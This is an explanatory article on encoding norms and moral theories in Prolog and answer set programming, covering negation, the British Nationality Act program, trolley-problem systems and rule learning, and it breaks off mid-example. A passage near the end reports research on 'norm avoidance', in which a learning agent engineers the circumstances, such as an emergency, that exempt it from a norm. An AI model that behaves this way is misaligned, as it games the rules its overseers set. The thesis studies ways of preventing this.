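# Machine ethics and norms in Prolog and other logic programming languages, and the problem of inconsistent rules

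## What does it mean to write norms as a logic program?

Machine ethics tries to make computers take account of right and wrong when they choose an action. One long-standing approach is to write moral, legal or social rules in a logic programming language. A program in such a language consists of facts and "if" rules, and the computer answers questions by drawing conclusions from them. The two main languages are Prolog, which Alain Colmerauer and Philippe Roussel built in Marseille in 1972, and the related answer set programming (ASP), which developed from the late 1980s onwards.

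A norm is a rule that makes something obligatory, forbidden or permitted for someone under certain conditions. A program's rule base consists of its norms and any other rules and standing facts the program uses.

Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi (2020), in *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics*, see transparency as the main attraction, because a person can read the rules and the program can list the ones behind a given decision. They add that ethical rules tolerate exceptions, which logic programming handles well. The readability claim is safest for individual rules, since it is much harder to tell by reading how several hundred of them behave together.

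### Facts, rules and queries

Take a small clinic with three norms. A doctor who treats a patient with a notifiable disease (one that doctors have to report to the health authorities) must report the case. A doctor must not discuss a patient with a relative unless the patient has consented. If the patient has consented, the doctor may. The first norm and some facts look like this in Prolog:

```
treats(chen, omar).
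has(omar, asthma).
has(omar, measles).
notifiable(measles).

obligatory(report(D, P)) :-
    treats(D, P), has(P, X), notifiable(X).
```

The first four lines are facts. The last two are a rule, in which the sign `:-` means "if" and a comma means "and". The part before the sign is the head, or conclusion, and the part after it is the body, or list of conditions. Names in lower case stand for particular things, and capital letters are variables that can stand for anything. The rule means that D is obliged to report P if D treats P, P has X, and X is notifiable.

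A user runs the program by posing a query, such as `obligatory(report(chen, omar))`. Prolog works backwards from it:

1. It searches for a fact or rule head that matches the query. The reporting rule matches once D stands for Chen and P for Omar.
2. The query gives way to three smaller ones, the conditions of the rule: `treats(chen, omar)`, `has(omar, X)` and `notifiable(X)`.
3. The first of these is a fact, so it succeeds.
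4. The second matches the fact about asthma, so X becomes asthma. But `notifiable(asthma)` matches nothing, and this attempt fails.
5. Prolog returns to the last point where it had an alternative and takes the fact about measles. `notifiable(measles)` is a fact, nothing remains to prove, and the answer is yes.

The user could also have used a variable in the query to ask who must report Omar, and Prolog would have returned Chen. The chain of steps serves as an explanation, since it lists every fact and rule used to reach the answer.

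Prolog tries rules in the order in which they appear in the program, and conditions from left to right. In *Answer Set Programming*, an updated version of a 2009 tutorial, Eiter, Ianni and Krennwallner (2026) give a short program for reversing a list, then swap two conditions in one of its rules. The new version is logically equivalent, but a query on it can run forever. This is awkward for norms, because nobody who drafts a statute expects the order of two conditions to decide whether a question gets an answer. Order makes no difference in answer set programming (ASP), which is one reason for the move from Prolog to ASP.

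### What the program cannot prove

The program needs some kind of "not" to express the "unless" in the second norm. Suppose Omar has two relatives, Yusuf and Lena, and has consented only to conversations with Yusuf.

```
relative(yusuf, omar).
relative(lena, omar).
consented(omar, yusuf).

forbidden(discuss(D, P, R)) :-
    treats(D, P), relative(R, P), not consented(P, R).
permitted(discuss(D, P, R)) :-
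    treats(D, P), relative(R, P), consented(P, R).
```

(Standard Prolog uses the symbol `\+` where this program has "not".) If a user asks whether Chen is forbidden to discuss Omar with Lena, Prolog reaches the last condition and tries to prove that Omar consented. It finds no fact or rule that proves this, so `not consented(omar, lena)` succeeds. Treating a statement as false because the program cannot prove it is called negation as failure.

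If Omar signs a form for Lena the next day, a clerk adds one fact and the prohibition no longer follows. Logicians call this reasoning nonmonotonic, meaning that new information can remove old conclusions, which never happens in classical logic.

Negation as failure is sound only under the closed-world assumption, which treats anything that can't be derived from the rule base as false. This is reasonable for consent, because a clinic that keeps its forms in order can treat a missing form as missing consent. But a fourth norm might permit a doctor to give penicillin to a patient who is not allergic to it. If the condition is written as `not allergic(P, penicillin)`, the program permits the injection for every patient whose allergies nobody has checked.

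The remedy is a second kind of negation, which Gelfond and Lifschitz (1991) added to logic programs in *Classical Negation in Logic Programs and Disjunctive Databases*. It is called explicit negation here, is also known as classical or strong negation, and is usually written with a minus sign. The statement `-allergic(omar, penicillin)` holds only if it is a fact or follows from a rule, such as one about negative test results. When the rule base contains nothing either way about Omar's allergies, `not allergic(omar, penicillin)` is true but `-allergic(omar, penicillin)` is not. The safe version of the fourth norm uses explicit negation.

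An author can also make the closed-world assumption for some predicates and not others. The rule `-consented(P, R) :- relative(R, P), not consented(P, R)` makes consent false when R is a relative of P and the program cannot derive that consent was given. It does not affect allergies, so an allergy the program cannot derive remains unknown. These choices look like details of syntax, but in a rule base of norms they are moral or legal decisions about who bears the risk of missing information.

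### Constraints and answer sets

Some rules, called integrity constraints, have no head. Each lists conditions that cannot all be true together. For example, `:- files(diaz), on_leave(diaz)` excludes any outcome in which Dr Diaz files a report while on leave. For every statement, ASP has a built-in constraint that excludes any outcome containing both the statement and its explicit negation.

To see what constraints act on, suppose the clinic wants one of its two doctors to file the measles report and does not mind which:

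```
files(chen) :- not files(diaz).
files(diaz) :- not files(chen).
```

Prolog cannot resolve this because its search is circular. To prove that Chen files, it must fail to prove that Diaz files, which requires first settling whether Chen files. An answer set programming (ASP) solver computes, without a query, every stable set of conclusions that the rules allow. Each such set is called an answer set.

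Gelfond and Lifschitz introduced the test for stability in *The Stable Model Semantics for Logic Programming* (1988). To test a guessed set of statements, we first delete every rule that has a condition "not B" where B is in the set. We then remove the remaining "not" conditions from the other rules. The set is stable if the statements that follow from the resulting rules are exactly those in the set.

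If we guess that Chen files and Diaz does not, we delete the second rule, because it requires that Chen not file. The first rule loses its only condition and becomes the fact that Chen files. This matches the guess, so the set in which only Chen files is an answer set, and by symmetry so is the set in which only Diaz files. If we guess that both file, we delete both rules and can derive nothing. If we guess that neither files, we derive that both do. Neither result matches its guess, so the program has exactly two answer sets. If we add the constraint above and the fact that Diaz is on leave, only the answer set in which Chen files remains.

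Other programs have no answer set. The shortest example is a single rule:

```
files(chen) :- not files(chen).
```

If the guess is that Chen does not file, the rule yields that Chen files. If the guess is instead that Chen files, the test deletes the rule and nothing supports the guess. Integrity constraints work the same way. Gupta, Rajasekharan and colleagues (2025) explain in *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP* that a constraint is shorthand for a rule of this self-defeating form with extra conditions. Whenever those conditions hold, no stable set can exist.

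In 1988 Gelfond and Lifschitz held that their definition did not apply to programs with several stable sets or none, because they wanted each program to have one correct set that settled what a query should return. In answer set programming (ASP), by contrast, several answer sets mean that a problem has several solutions, and none means that it has no solution. For a rule base of norms, having no answer set is one form of inconsistency. Dyoub and colleagues note that an ASP program without constraints and without circles through "not" coincides with a Prolog program.

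### Obligation, prohibition and permission

Deontic logic is the logic of obligation, prohibition and permission. In its standard system, one of the three is enough to define the others. *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints* (Hatschka, Ciabattoni and Eiter, 2023) gives the usual definitions, where O means "it is obligatory that" and ¬ means "not". p is forbidden when its absence is obligatory (Fp = O¬p), and permitted when its absence is not obligatory (Pp = ¬O¬p).

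Jørgensen's dilemma is an old worry about whether norms belong in a logic at all. Logical inference carries truth from premises to conclusions, and a command such as "report the case!" is neither true nor false, yet people plainly do reason from norms to norms. The two common ways of programming norms amount to two ways around this dilemma.

The clinic program takes the first way. It has ordinary predicates named `obligatory`, `forbidden` and `permitted`, and what it derives is a description: under these rules, Chen has a duty to report. That is true or false like any other statement. Whether Chen in fact reports is a separate matter, so a further rule can pick out breaches:

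```
violated(A) :- obligatory(A), not done(A).
```

A drawback is that the three words have no built-in meaning in the program. A programmer could replace `forbidden` with `purple` throughout and every query would give the same result. The definitions linking the three notions hold only if somebody writes them as rules, and there is more than one way to do so. The rule `permitted(A) :- action(A), not forbidden(A)` permits every action the rule base doesn't forbid. The clinic's third norm instead grants a permission based on a signed form.

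Gupta and colleagues take the second way and treat a norm as a constraint on action. The duty to report becomes:

```
:- treats(D, P), has(P, X), notifiable(X), not report(D, P).
```

The constraint removes every answer set in which a doctor treats a notifiable case and does not report it. It uses no predicate for obligation. The scheme for the simplest norms, those without conditions, is as follows.

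| Notion | Definition through obligation | As a constraint (Gupta and colleagues) | What the constraint removes |
|---|---|---|---|
| p is obligatory | Op | `:- not p` | answer sets without p |
| p is forbidden | O¬p | `:- not -p` | answer sets without the explicit negation of p |
| p is permitted | ¬O¬p | `:- -p` | answer sets with the explicit negation of p |

Gupta and colleagues stress that constraints only check. The duty to report never makes it true that Chen reports. Other rules have to generate reporting and not reporting as options, and the constraint then rules out some of them. This suits a machine that is choosing among plans better than it suits an adviser, because the program contains no statement "Chen must report" to query, and an answer set that satisfies the constraint contains no breach to detect. Gupta and colleagues work around this by letting certain events switch a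 constraint off. Hatschka and colleagues use weak constraints, which an answer set may violate for a stated penalty.

The line for permission is the least convincing of the three. Permission ordinarily leaves people free to refrain, but this line removes any outcome in which the permitted act explicitly does not happen. If a doctor has Omar's consent but decides to say nothing to Yusuf, and the program records that decision as an explicit negation, the line removes that outcome.

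### The British Nationality Act program

The best-known attempt to write real legislation as a logic program began in the summer of 1983 at Imperial College London. Sergot, Sadri and colleagues translated a large part of the British Nationality Act 1981 into Prolog and described the work in *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program* (1986). The group included Robert Kowalski, a founder of logic programming.

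They chose the Act partly because it was controversial. It created several new classes of citizenship, and they hoped that a formal version might help clarify the dispute. The Act was also a practical choice because it consists mostly of definitions, is fairly self-contained, and in 1983 was so new that no case law had built up around it.

Under section 1(1), a person born in the United Kingdom after the Act came into force is a British citizen if, at the time of the birth, the father or mother is a British citizen or is settled in the country. A first version of the part about citizen parents, in the notation used for the clinic, would be:

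```
citizen(X) :-
    born_in_uk(X), born_on(X, Date), after_commencement(Date),
    parent(Z, X), citizen_on(Z, Date).
```

A similar rule covers settled parents. Sergot and colleagues valued the translation because it is close enough to the English for a lawyer to check. But they found it was wrong when they reached section 1(3), which gives a right of registration to certain people who are not citizens by virtue of subsection (1) or (2). To apply that section, the program has to record the date a person became a citizen and the subsection under which they did so. They therefore changed the rule's conclusion from "X is a citizen" to "X acquires citizenship on this date by this section", and added a rule that X is a citizen from that date for as long as X is alive and has not lost citizenship.

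Section 48, which covers children born after a parent's death, also required extra rules. The Act counts a man as the father of his legitimate children only, and under section 47 a child can become legitimate when the parents marry later. Being a parent could therefore begin on a particular date, so Sergot and colleagues had to rewrite every rule that mentioned parents. They concede that such repeated revision would be bad method in ordinary programming, but argue that a formalised statute is more like a set of axioms than a program. People can prove theorems rigorously from axioms but have no rigorous way to justify the axioms themselves, so they must rely on trial and error. Sergot and colleagues also report that once there were hundreds of rules, whether a change was easy or required major restructuring was "largely a matter of luck", depending on whether someone had happened to pick a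 convenient predicate early on.

The program worked much like the clinic example, except that the user supplied most of the facts. In the worked example, the user wants to know whether Peter, born on 3 May 1983, was a British citizen on 16 January 1984. Working backwards, the system asked for Peter's date and place of birth, then his father's name, William, and then the details of William's own birth and his status at the end of 1982. It confirmed that Peter was a citizen under section 1(1). The user could type "why" at a prompt to see which rules had led to that question, and "how" at the end to see the derivation.

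#### The abandoned infant

Negation as failure was adequate for most of the Act, including its negative provisions, which were written as exceptions to general rules. It was inadequate for section 1(2). The law presumes that a newborn found abandoned in the United Kingdom was born there, after the Act took effect, to a parent who qualifies under section 1(1), "unless the contrary is shown". The natural translation makes the infant a citizen if it is *not* the case that the infant was *not* born to a qualifying parent, with a similar double negative for the place and date of birth.

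Suppose both negations are negation as failure, and nobody knows who the parents are. The program cannot prove that the infant has a qualifying parent, so "was not born to a qualifying parent" succeeds. The outer "not" then fails, and the infant is not a citizen, even though the Act was meant to give citizenship to exactly this child.

Sergot and colleagues saw that the outer "not" should mean failure to prove, while the inner one should be a real negation that somebody has to establish. Their Prolog had only the first kind, so they replaced the inner negations with positive conditions that the program could try and fail to prove. "Not born in the UK" became "born outside the UK". For the parents, they wrote a rule that required both father and mother to be identified and neither to be a citizen or settled in the UK, so that an unknown parent now counted in the child's favour. The program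 still had to prove those negative conditions for each parent. The Act was too large for them to define the conditions in full, so they left them as questions for the user.

Explicit negation, introduced in 1991, lets a programmer write the condition about parents in one line, `not -born_to_qualifying_parent(X)`, with the meaning the drafters intended. The programmer must still specify what would count as grounds for concluding that X was not born to a qualifying parent.

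The exercise also revealed a gap in the law. If the parents are later identified and neither qualifies, the program withdraws its conclusion that the child is a citizen, as a nonmonotonic program should. Sergot and colleagues found no provision in the Act for a child who loses citizenship this way, and the drafters seem not to have considered the case.

#### Vague terms and stated limits

The Act contains phrases such as "good character" and "sufficient knowledge of English" without defining them. Because they occur only at the lowest level of detail, Sergot and colleagues could leave them undefined too. They write that the simplest treatment is to assume that such a term applies and attach it to the answer as a proviso, so that Peter is a citizen if he is of good character. They considered rules of thumb drawn from past cases and deliberately left them out. COHUBICOL's *The British Nationality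 Act as a logic program (Sergot et al. 1986)*, an assessment by a research project on computational law, points to a weakness in leaving such terms to the user, since only courts and tribunals can settle authoritatively what a vague term means, and an answer based on the user's reading may not match theirs.

The group also had trouble with counterfactual provisions, such as those covering people who would have become citizens if they had not died. They had to write separate rules for the living and the dead, which they call extremely tedious.

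Fariba Sadri, then a student, translated about 50 of the Act's 73 pages in two months without expert legal help. The full set came to about 500 rules, of which about 150 were running by December 1983 on a microcomputer with 128 kilobytes of memory. The group ran only a limited number of test cases and never intended to build a finished product. They say they addressed only the mechanical application of rules to individual cases, not legal reasoning in general. They also warn that the closed-world assumption is risky in law, where it is notoriously hard to find every provision that bears on a case. COHUBICOL makes the same point in objecting to treating the Act as a single instrument, independent of the law around it.

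*Confidently Wrong* (2026), a study of how language models evaluate rules with chained exceptions, places the program at the start of a forty-year history and tests its models on the same Act. *Can Legislation Be Made Machine-Readable in PROLEG?* (2026) describes a Prolog-based system, first designed around a theory of proof in Japanese law, that separates rules, exceptions and the facts of a case.

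The 1986 program is an incomplete model for machine ethics, though, because most of its rules determine who has a certain status, and very few concern what anybody must or may do. One clause permits the Secretary of State to relax a time limit in special circumstances. Sergot and colleagues encoded it as a second rule with an extra condition, that the Secretary of State has decided to do so. This was enough for working out who is a citizen, so their program never had to represent a permission.

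## Which moral theories have been programmed this way?

Unlike the British Nationality Act, moral theories rarely come as a list of rules, so anyone who programs one must first decide what its rules are. Most of this work draws on two traditions. Consequentialist theories judge an action by its results, and deontological theories judge it at least partly by whether it conforms to a duty. In *Action Languages Based Actual Causality for Computational Ethics*, Sarmiento, Inoue and colleagues (2022) list nine principles from these traditions that researchers have formalised, and remark that newer approaches such as the ethics of care are less suited to formalisation.

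### Lying to a murderer

Ganascia (2007), in *Ethical System Formalization using Non-Monotonic Logics*, wrote separate ASP programs for the ethics of Aristotle, Immanuel Kant and Benjamin Constant, and tested the programs with a solver. Kant held that you must tell the truth even to a murderer who asks where your friend is hiding, and his contemporary Constant disagreed.

The Aristotelian program picks an action that achieves the goal, here answering the question, and is not unjust. Roughly, an action is unjust if its worst consequence is worse than that of an alternative. The user has to supply the consequences and the ranking. Ganascia ranks lying and murder with two default rules:

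```
worse(tell(Speaker, lie), Other) :- not better(tell(Speaker, lie), Other).
worse(murder, Other) :- not better(murder, Other).
```

The program treats lying as worse than any other act unless it can derive that lying is better, and it treats murder the same way. Since no rule compares the two, it derives both that lying is worse than murder and that murder is worse than lying. The solver reports no error. In half of the answer sets you tell the truth and betray your friend, and in the other half you lie. Adding the fact that lying is better than murder removes every answer set in which you betray your friend, but as Ganascia says, the theory offers no general principle from which to derive that fact.

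Kant wanted a test that needs no ranking. His categorical imperative allows you to act only on a maxim, or personal rule, that you could will everyone to follow. In simplified notation, the core of the program is:

```
maxim(P, lie) :- person(P), maxim(me, lie).
untrusted(P) :- maxim(P, lie).
trusted(P) :- person(P), not untrusted(P).
ideal_world :- trusted(P).
:- not ideal_world.
```

If I adopt lying as my maxim, the first rule gives everyone the same maxim. I can then trust nobody, so the program cannot derive an ideal world, and the constraint removes that answer set. In the remaining answer sets, I tell the truth and my friend dies. Lying is still possible in the program. When Ganascia adds a rule under which Peter lies to prevent a murder, the only result is that I stop trusting Peter.

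The program's author put the claim that universal lying would destroy trust into the second rule, so the program doesn't discover it. The program also doesn't address an old difficulty with Kant's test, how to describe the maxim. If my maxim is to lie only to murderers, everyone can adopt it and I can still trust what people tell me when I am not planning to kill anyone. Whether the program forbids this narrower maxim depends on whether its author counts someone who lies only to murderers as untrusted.

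Constant thought that there are many principles, some more specific than others, and that the most specific one should decide. You must tell the truth, but you don't owe it to someone who does not deserve it. In the program, the duty of truthfulness applies unless the program can derive that the listener is undeserving:

```
principle(tell(P, Q, truth)) :- not undeserving(Q, tell(P, Q, truth)).
principle(tell(P, Q, lie)) :- undeserving(Q, tell(P, Q, truth)).
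```

Every answer set now contains the lie. Ganascia points out that nobody had to state that lying is better than denouncing a friend. The program still makes a comparison, though, because a listener is undeserving if the worst consequence of the truth is worse than the lie. It uses the default rule about murder to decide this, and the opposite default, about lying, does not affect the verdict.

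Writing the programs also showed that Kant's version of `tell` needs only a speaker, while Constant's also needs a listener. Ganascia takes this to mean that Kant saw speech as a public act and Constant saw it as communication between particular people.

### Trolleys, juries and counterfactuals

Luís Moniz Pereira and Ari Saptawijaya have programmed a different set of moral ideas, mainly using variants of the trolley problem. A runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In the Bystander case, you can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one man. In the Footbridge case, you can stop it only by shoving a heavy man into its path. Many people accept diverting the trolley but reject shoving the man. One explanation is the doctrine of double effect, according to which it can be permissible to cause harm as a side effect of doing good, but not as the means.

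Saptawijaya and Pereira, in *Logic Programming for Modeling Morality* (2016), describe three systems. ACORDA uses abduction, a search for hypotheses that would make a goal true. Here the hypotheses are the available actions and the goal is to save the five. An integrity constraint excludes any solution that involves intentional killing, which rules out the shove. A preference rule then selects the remaining solution with the fewest deaths, so in the Bystander case the program diverts the trolley. ACORDA was tested against the majority view in an earlier study of people's trolley judgments, so it models common opinion, and its success does not show that this opinion is right.

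Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia (2017), in *A Declarative Modular Framework for Representing and Applying Ethical Principles*, object that this approach leaves out the moral reasoning. The programmer writes a rule for that specific action which classifies shoving the man as an intentional killing, so the program does not work this out itself. Each new dilemma therefore needs a new program.

Probabilistic EPA handles uncertainty about what happened. In the example, a jury knows that the man from the footbridge is dead and that the defendant was on the bridge, but nobody saw a shove. The program calculates the probability of an intentional shove from two pieces of evidence, whether the defendant was running in a hurry and whether the bridge was slippery. It returns a guilty verdict only if the probability reaches 0.95, the figure chosen for "beyond reasonable doubt". New evidence can change the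 probability and so overturn an earlier verdict.

QUALM partly answers the objection about intentional killing, because it uses a counterfactual to test whether a harm was a means. If the goal would have failed without the harm, the harm was a means and double effect forbids the action. Saptawijaya and Pereira report using the test to distinguish terror bombing from tactical bombing in *Logic Programming Applied to Machine Ethics*.

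In the longest example, the side track loops back towards the five, so diverting the trolley saves them only if it hits a heavy man on the loop and stops. It is a foggy day and the track looks straight. Simplified, the rules are:

```
hit(Y) :- divert, on_sidetrack(Y).
saved :- sidetrack(straight), divert.
saved :- sidetrack(loop), hit(Y), heavy(Y).
sidetrack(straight) :- foggy.
sidetrack(loop) :- not foggy.
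```

To run the test, QUALM keeps the diversion, makes it false that the trolley hits the man, and checks whether the five are still saved. In fog, they are still saved under the rule for straight tracks, so the man's death is a side effect and the diversion is permissible. When the fog lifts, only the rule for loops applies. The five then die without the collision, so the same diversion becomes impermissible. Saptawijaya and Pereira intend this result because they judge the action from the agent's point of view. But most philosophers think that diverting the trolley onto the loop is permissible, so the program can also apply the doctrine of triple effect, which permits an action done because a harm will occur, but not one done in order to bring the harm about.

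In the next part of the story, a man on the loop is too light to stop the trolley. The agent pushes a heavy cart into its path, unaware that a heavy man is inside. According to Saptawijaya and Pereira, the five would have died if the trolley had not hit this man, so the agent needs triple effect to justify the push. But their printed rules include the fact that the cart is heavy enough, so the cart alone would have stopped the trolley and the counterfactual fails.

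The slip exposes a weakness in the test. If two causes are each sufficient for a result, it would have occurred without either one, so neither passes the test. This is called overdetermination, and Sarmiento and colleagues argue that machine ethics has largely avoided it. In their example, two factories discharge waste into a lake at the same time, and either discharge alone would have left a village without drinking water. Under a simple counterfactual test, neither factory counts as a cause. Sarmiento and colleagues instead use a test from legal theory, under which an event counts as a cause if it was a necessary part of some set of conditions sufficient for the result. They translated a definition based on it into ASP and proved the translation sound and complete.

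QUALM can also switch moral rules on and off. In one example, a robot has to rescue a princess guarded by a giant spider and a human ninja. Its utilitarian rule allows a fight only if its survival score is above 0.6, so it chooses to fight the ninja (0.7) rather than the spider (0.4). The princess then forbids it to kill humans. No action satisfies both rules, so the query fails, which at least reveals the conflict. She settles it by adding a knight's rule, which requires the robot to save her whatever the risk. The robot fights the spider and does not survive.

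### One framework for several theories

Berreby and colleagues wanted to "displace the burden of moral reasoning from the programmer to the program itself". Their ASP framework has four parts. An action model determines which events follow from an action, and a causal model records what caused what. Neither contains any ethics. A model of the Good classifies events as good or bad and assigns them weights, and a model of the Right determines which actions are permissible. A user can replace one part and keep the others.

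One condition of double effect becomes this rule, in simplified notation:

```
impermissible(Action) :-
    causes(Action, Harm), bad(Harm),
    causes(Harm, Benefit), good(Benefit).
```

An action is impermissible if it causes a bad event that causes a good one. This rule isn't specific to trolleys or killing, so it applies to any scenario for which someone has written the other parts of the program.

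In the demonstration, a doctor compares three treatments, each given to 100 patients. Alpha cures 15 and kills 20, Beta cures 30 and kills 25, and Gamma cures 50 and kills 30. The rest stay ill. Thirty of Gamma's cures depend on organs from the 30 patients it kills. Berreby and colleagues ran eight principles with two accounts of the Good, one based on helpfulness and the other on respect for the right to life.

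| Principle | Forbidden if the good is helpfulness | Forbidden if the good is respect for the right to life |
|---|---|---|
| No purely harmful actions | none | none |
| Least bad worst consequence | Beta, Gamma | Beta, Gamma |
| Benefits must outweigh costs | Alpha | none |
| Act utilitarianism (best overall result) | Alpha, Beta | Beta, Gamma |
| Rule utilitarianism (best general rule) | none | none |
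| Code of conduct against killing | all three | all three |
| Kant's ban on using people merely as means | all three | all three |
| Double effect | Alpha, Gamma | Gamma |

Act utilitarianism switches from Gamma to Alpha when the definition of the good changes from helpfulness to respect for rights. Under helpfulness, the program subtracts deaths from cures and gets −5, 5 and 20. Under respect for rights, it counts every event that affects people without violating the right as good, so patients who stay ill count as much as patients who recover, and the totals become 60, 50 and 40. Few people would rank treatments this way, but a reader can trace the ranking to the rules in a few minutes.

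The Kantian row is more doubtful. Its rule forbids any action that affects people in a way the agent did not aim at. The doctor aims to cure, so a treatment that fails to help one patient breaks the rule. Kant's objection was to using people merely as means, which is much narrower. Berreby and colleagues acknowledge that their translation is one of many possible.

The program now does the causal reasoning that the programmer used to do, but the programmer still has to enter the weights, the doctor's aim and the decision to class all three treatments as "uncertain cures". Rule utilitarianism permits Alpha, which kills more patients than it cures, because this classification means the rule is judged on the three treatments together. The framework also gives the doctor eight separate verdicts, and Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi (2019), in *Learning Answer Set Programming Rules For Ethical Machines*,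 criticise it for offering no way to combine them into a decision.

### Learning rules from judged cases

Another line of work uses inductive logic programming, a form of machine learning whose output is a logic program, to learn rules from cases. The user supplies background facts, positive examples and negative examples. The system then searches for rules that, together with the facts, imply all the positive examples and none of the negative ones.

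The computer scientist Michael Anderson and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson applied this approach to the ethics of W. D. Ross. Ross held that we have several prima facie duties, each of which binds us unless a stronger one overrides it. He gave no procedure for deciding which duty is stronger in a given case, and the Andersons set out to learn one from experts' verdicts.

Their system MedEthEx deals with one kind of dilemma, in which a competent adult has refused a recommended treatment and the health worker can either accept the refusal or try to change the patient's mind. Experts score how far each option satisfies or violates each duty, on a scale from −2 to 2, and say which option is right. The system uses these judgments to learn the relation `supersedes(A1, A2)`, which means that action A1 is ethically preferable to action A2. Anderson, Anderson and Armen report that this dilemma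 allows 18 combinations of scores for three duties, and that four training cases produced a principle covering the other fourteen. A later system, EthEl, applies a learned principle to care of the elderly. According to CogSci Summaries, EthEl decides when to remind a patient to take medication and when a refusal is serious enough to contact an overseer.

*GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) extended the method to any choice between two actions. In one example, a car can take control from a driver who keeps drifting out of the lane on an empty road. Taking control scores 1 for staying in lane and −1 for respecting the driver's autonomy, while leaving the driver alone scores −1 and 1. The ethicist prefers taking control. GenEth subtracts the worse action's scores from the better action's, which gives 2 for the lane and −2 for autonomy, and stores the reverse as a negative example.

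Learning starts from a principle so general that it makes every action preferable to every other. GenEth gradually raises the differences the principle requires, until it accepts no negative example. If this also shuts out a positive example, GenEth adds an alternative clause to cover it. After six cases, the learned principle made one action preferable to another if at least one of these held:

- it is at least 1 point better at staying in lane;
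- it is at least 1 point better at preventing a collision;
- it is at least 1 point better at preventing harm to people;
- it is at least 1 point better at keeping to the speed limit, and at most 1 point worse at preventing harm;
- it is at most 1 point worse on each of lane, autonomy, speed limit and harm.

This principle fits all six cases, but it is easy to find a seventh that causes trouble. A child runs into the road and the driver swerves out of the lane to miss her, while the automatic system would have stayed in the lane and hit her. The clause about lanes favors taking control, but the clause about harm favors leaving the driver alone, so GenEth ranks the two actions equally. Anderson and Anderson expect further cases to refine the principle, and the software suggests what kinds of case to add, but the two actions remain tied until somebody enters a case like this one.

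GenEth handles contradictions between the cases themselves by using them to refine the case descriptions. If two cases have identical scores but opposite verdicts, and both verdicts are correct, the description must be leaving something out. The ethicist has to add a feature that distinguishes the cases or use a finer scale.

To evaluate GenEth, Anderson and Anderson asked five ethicists 28 questions from four domains. The ethicists agreed with the system in 123 of 140 answers (88%), and a majority agreed with it on every question. However, about 60% of the questions were training cases, and one of the five was the project's own ethicist, who agreed every time. Without that person, the figure is 95 of 112 (85%). The results are decent evidence that ethicists can agree about such cases, but much weaker evidence that the learned principles work on new ones.

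#### Rules for customer service

Dyoub and colleagues apply inductive logic programming to company codes of conduct, which demand honesty or confidentiality without specifying what that means in a particular conversation. In their main example, a customer asks about a product and the employee replies that it is environmentally friendly, which is irrelevant to the question. A trainer marks the reply as unethical. From three examples of unethical replies and two of acceptable ones, a system called XHAIL learned this rule in under two seconds:

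```
unethical(V) :- sensitiveSlogan(V), not relevant(V), answer(V).
```

Four of the five examples were placeholders with names like `xxx`. XHAIL also has to relearn everything whenever a case is added, and it slows down badly as cases accumulate. *Towards Ethical Machines Via Logic Programming* (Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi, 2019) therefore uses ILED, which revises its existing rules case by case. The worked example begins with an unsupported claim that a product is a healthy way to lose weight. From this case alone, ILED learned the rule that every answer is unethical. A second case, with an acceptable answer backed by evidence, narrowed the rule to answers without supporting evidence. Dyoub and colleagues had tried the method only on a small set of their own examples, and named a test in real chats as future work.

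### Testing the case for logic programming

In their 2020 review, Dyoub and colleagues add that learning needs few examples, a fourth attraction alongside readable rules, explanations and room for exceptions.

The argument from exceptions is convincing. The program that models Constant's theory states a general duty and a justified exception to it in two short rules, and new information can change which rule applies to a case.

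There is some experimental support for the readability of logic programs. Dyoub and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Muggleton and colleagues, in which participants could not work out a relational concept from the data but could apply the definition that an inductive logic programming system had learned. But applying a rule is easier than noticing that it is wrong, and errors easily get past readers of the papers in this field. In Ganascia's printed Kantian program, the rule for the ideal world has an extra "not", left out of the version above, which would make the program demand distrust and recommend the lie. The double-effect rules of Berreby and colleagues refer to the cost-benefit principle by a name that no other rule uses, so that condition could never apply. One confidentiality rule in Dyoub and colleagues forbids telling a client about themselves when some other client lacks authorisation.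 All three are probably copying errors, but they appear in programs short enough to read in a few minutes.

Explanations have a similar limit. Costantini (2024), in *Ensuring Trustworthy and Ethical Behaviour in Intelligent Logical Agents*, writes that logical agents are explainable "'by design' (or almost)", since a proof translates easily into ordinary language. But a proof doesn't justify the rules it uses. ACORDA's proof could show that it rejected the shove because shoving is intentional killing, and the only basis for that classification is that a programmer wrote it down.

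The claim that a few examples are enough needs the most qualification. Four cases were enough for MedEthEx because its designers had already reduced the dilemma to three duties and 18 combinations. XHAIL needed five because someone had already decided which replies were sensitive slogans and which were relevant. Deciding whether a remark is relevant, or whether a refusal of treatment violates a duty by one point or two, takes much of the moral judgment, and people did this before the learning began. Dyoub and colleagues themselves doubt that anyone can measure duties on a scale from −2 to 2.

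Nearly all the demonstrations are also small dilemmas that the researchers invented or borrowed. Sarmiento and colleagues observe that thought experiments have few relevant factors, very few possible actions, and outcomes that are certain. They judge that existing solutions are still far from coping with real situations, and mainly blame the lack of proper causal reasoning. Better causal reasoning would not solve the problem of describing a case to the program, which a person has to do in all these systems.

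### Where the approach stands now

Researchers are still encoding norms, as Gupta and colleagues did in 2025, but several newer projects use logic to supervise an agent whose behaviour is produced by other means. Sarmiento and colleagues want an ethical supervisor that designers can embed in other agents. Costantini argues that checks before deployment are not enough for agents that keep learning, and proposes logical rules that an agent uses to monitor itself while it runs.

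Alcaraz's doctoral thesis, *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026), combines logical supervision with reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from rewards. Alcaraz argues that explicit rules are transparent but work poorly in large, uncertain environments, while learning works in such environments but gives no guarantee about what the agent has learned. In the thesis's system, π-NoCCHIO, the agent learns its task while symbolic advisors, representing different stakeholders, exchange arguments about whether a norm applies in the current situation. A separate algorithm extracts those arguments from data, because writing them all by hand would limit the system to small problems. The tests of the supervised agent are again modest and use simulated taxi environments.

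Alcaraz also identifies a problem with norms that have exceptions. A learning agent can learn to bring about the circumstances in which a norm no longer applies, which Alcaraz calls norm avoidance. For instance, a taxi that may speed only in an emergency could gain by creating one. The thesis proposes and compares several ways of training agents not to do this.

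## How can a program that runs without error contain conflicting norms?

When the princess's orders to the rescue robot conflicted, its query failed and she could see that something was wrong, but many programs give no such sign. Wright's *A Deontic Logic for Programming Rightful Machines* discusses an example from the Argentine legal philosopher Carlos Alchourrón. One statute requires courts to punish anyone who intentionally kills a person, and another forbids them to punish minors. The two statutes conflict when a minor who has intentionally killed someone comes before a court.

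### Two proofs and no warning

Call the minor Kim. In Prolog, the law and the case look like this:

```
killed(kim).
minor(kim).

obligatory(punish(X)) :- killed(X).
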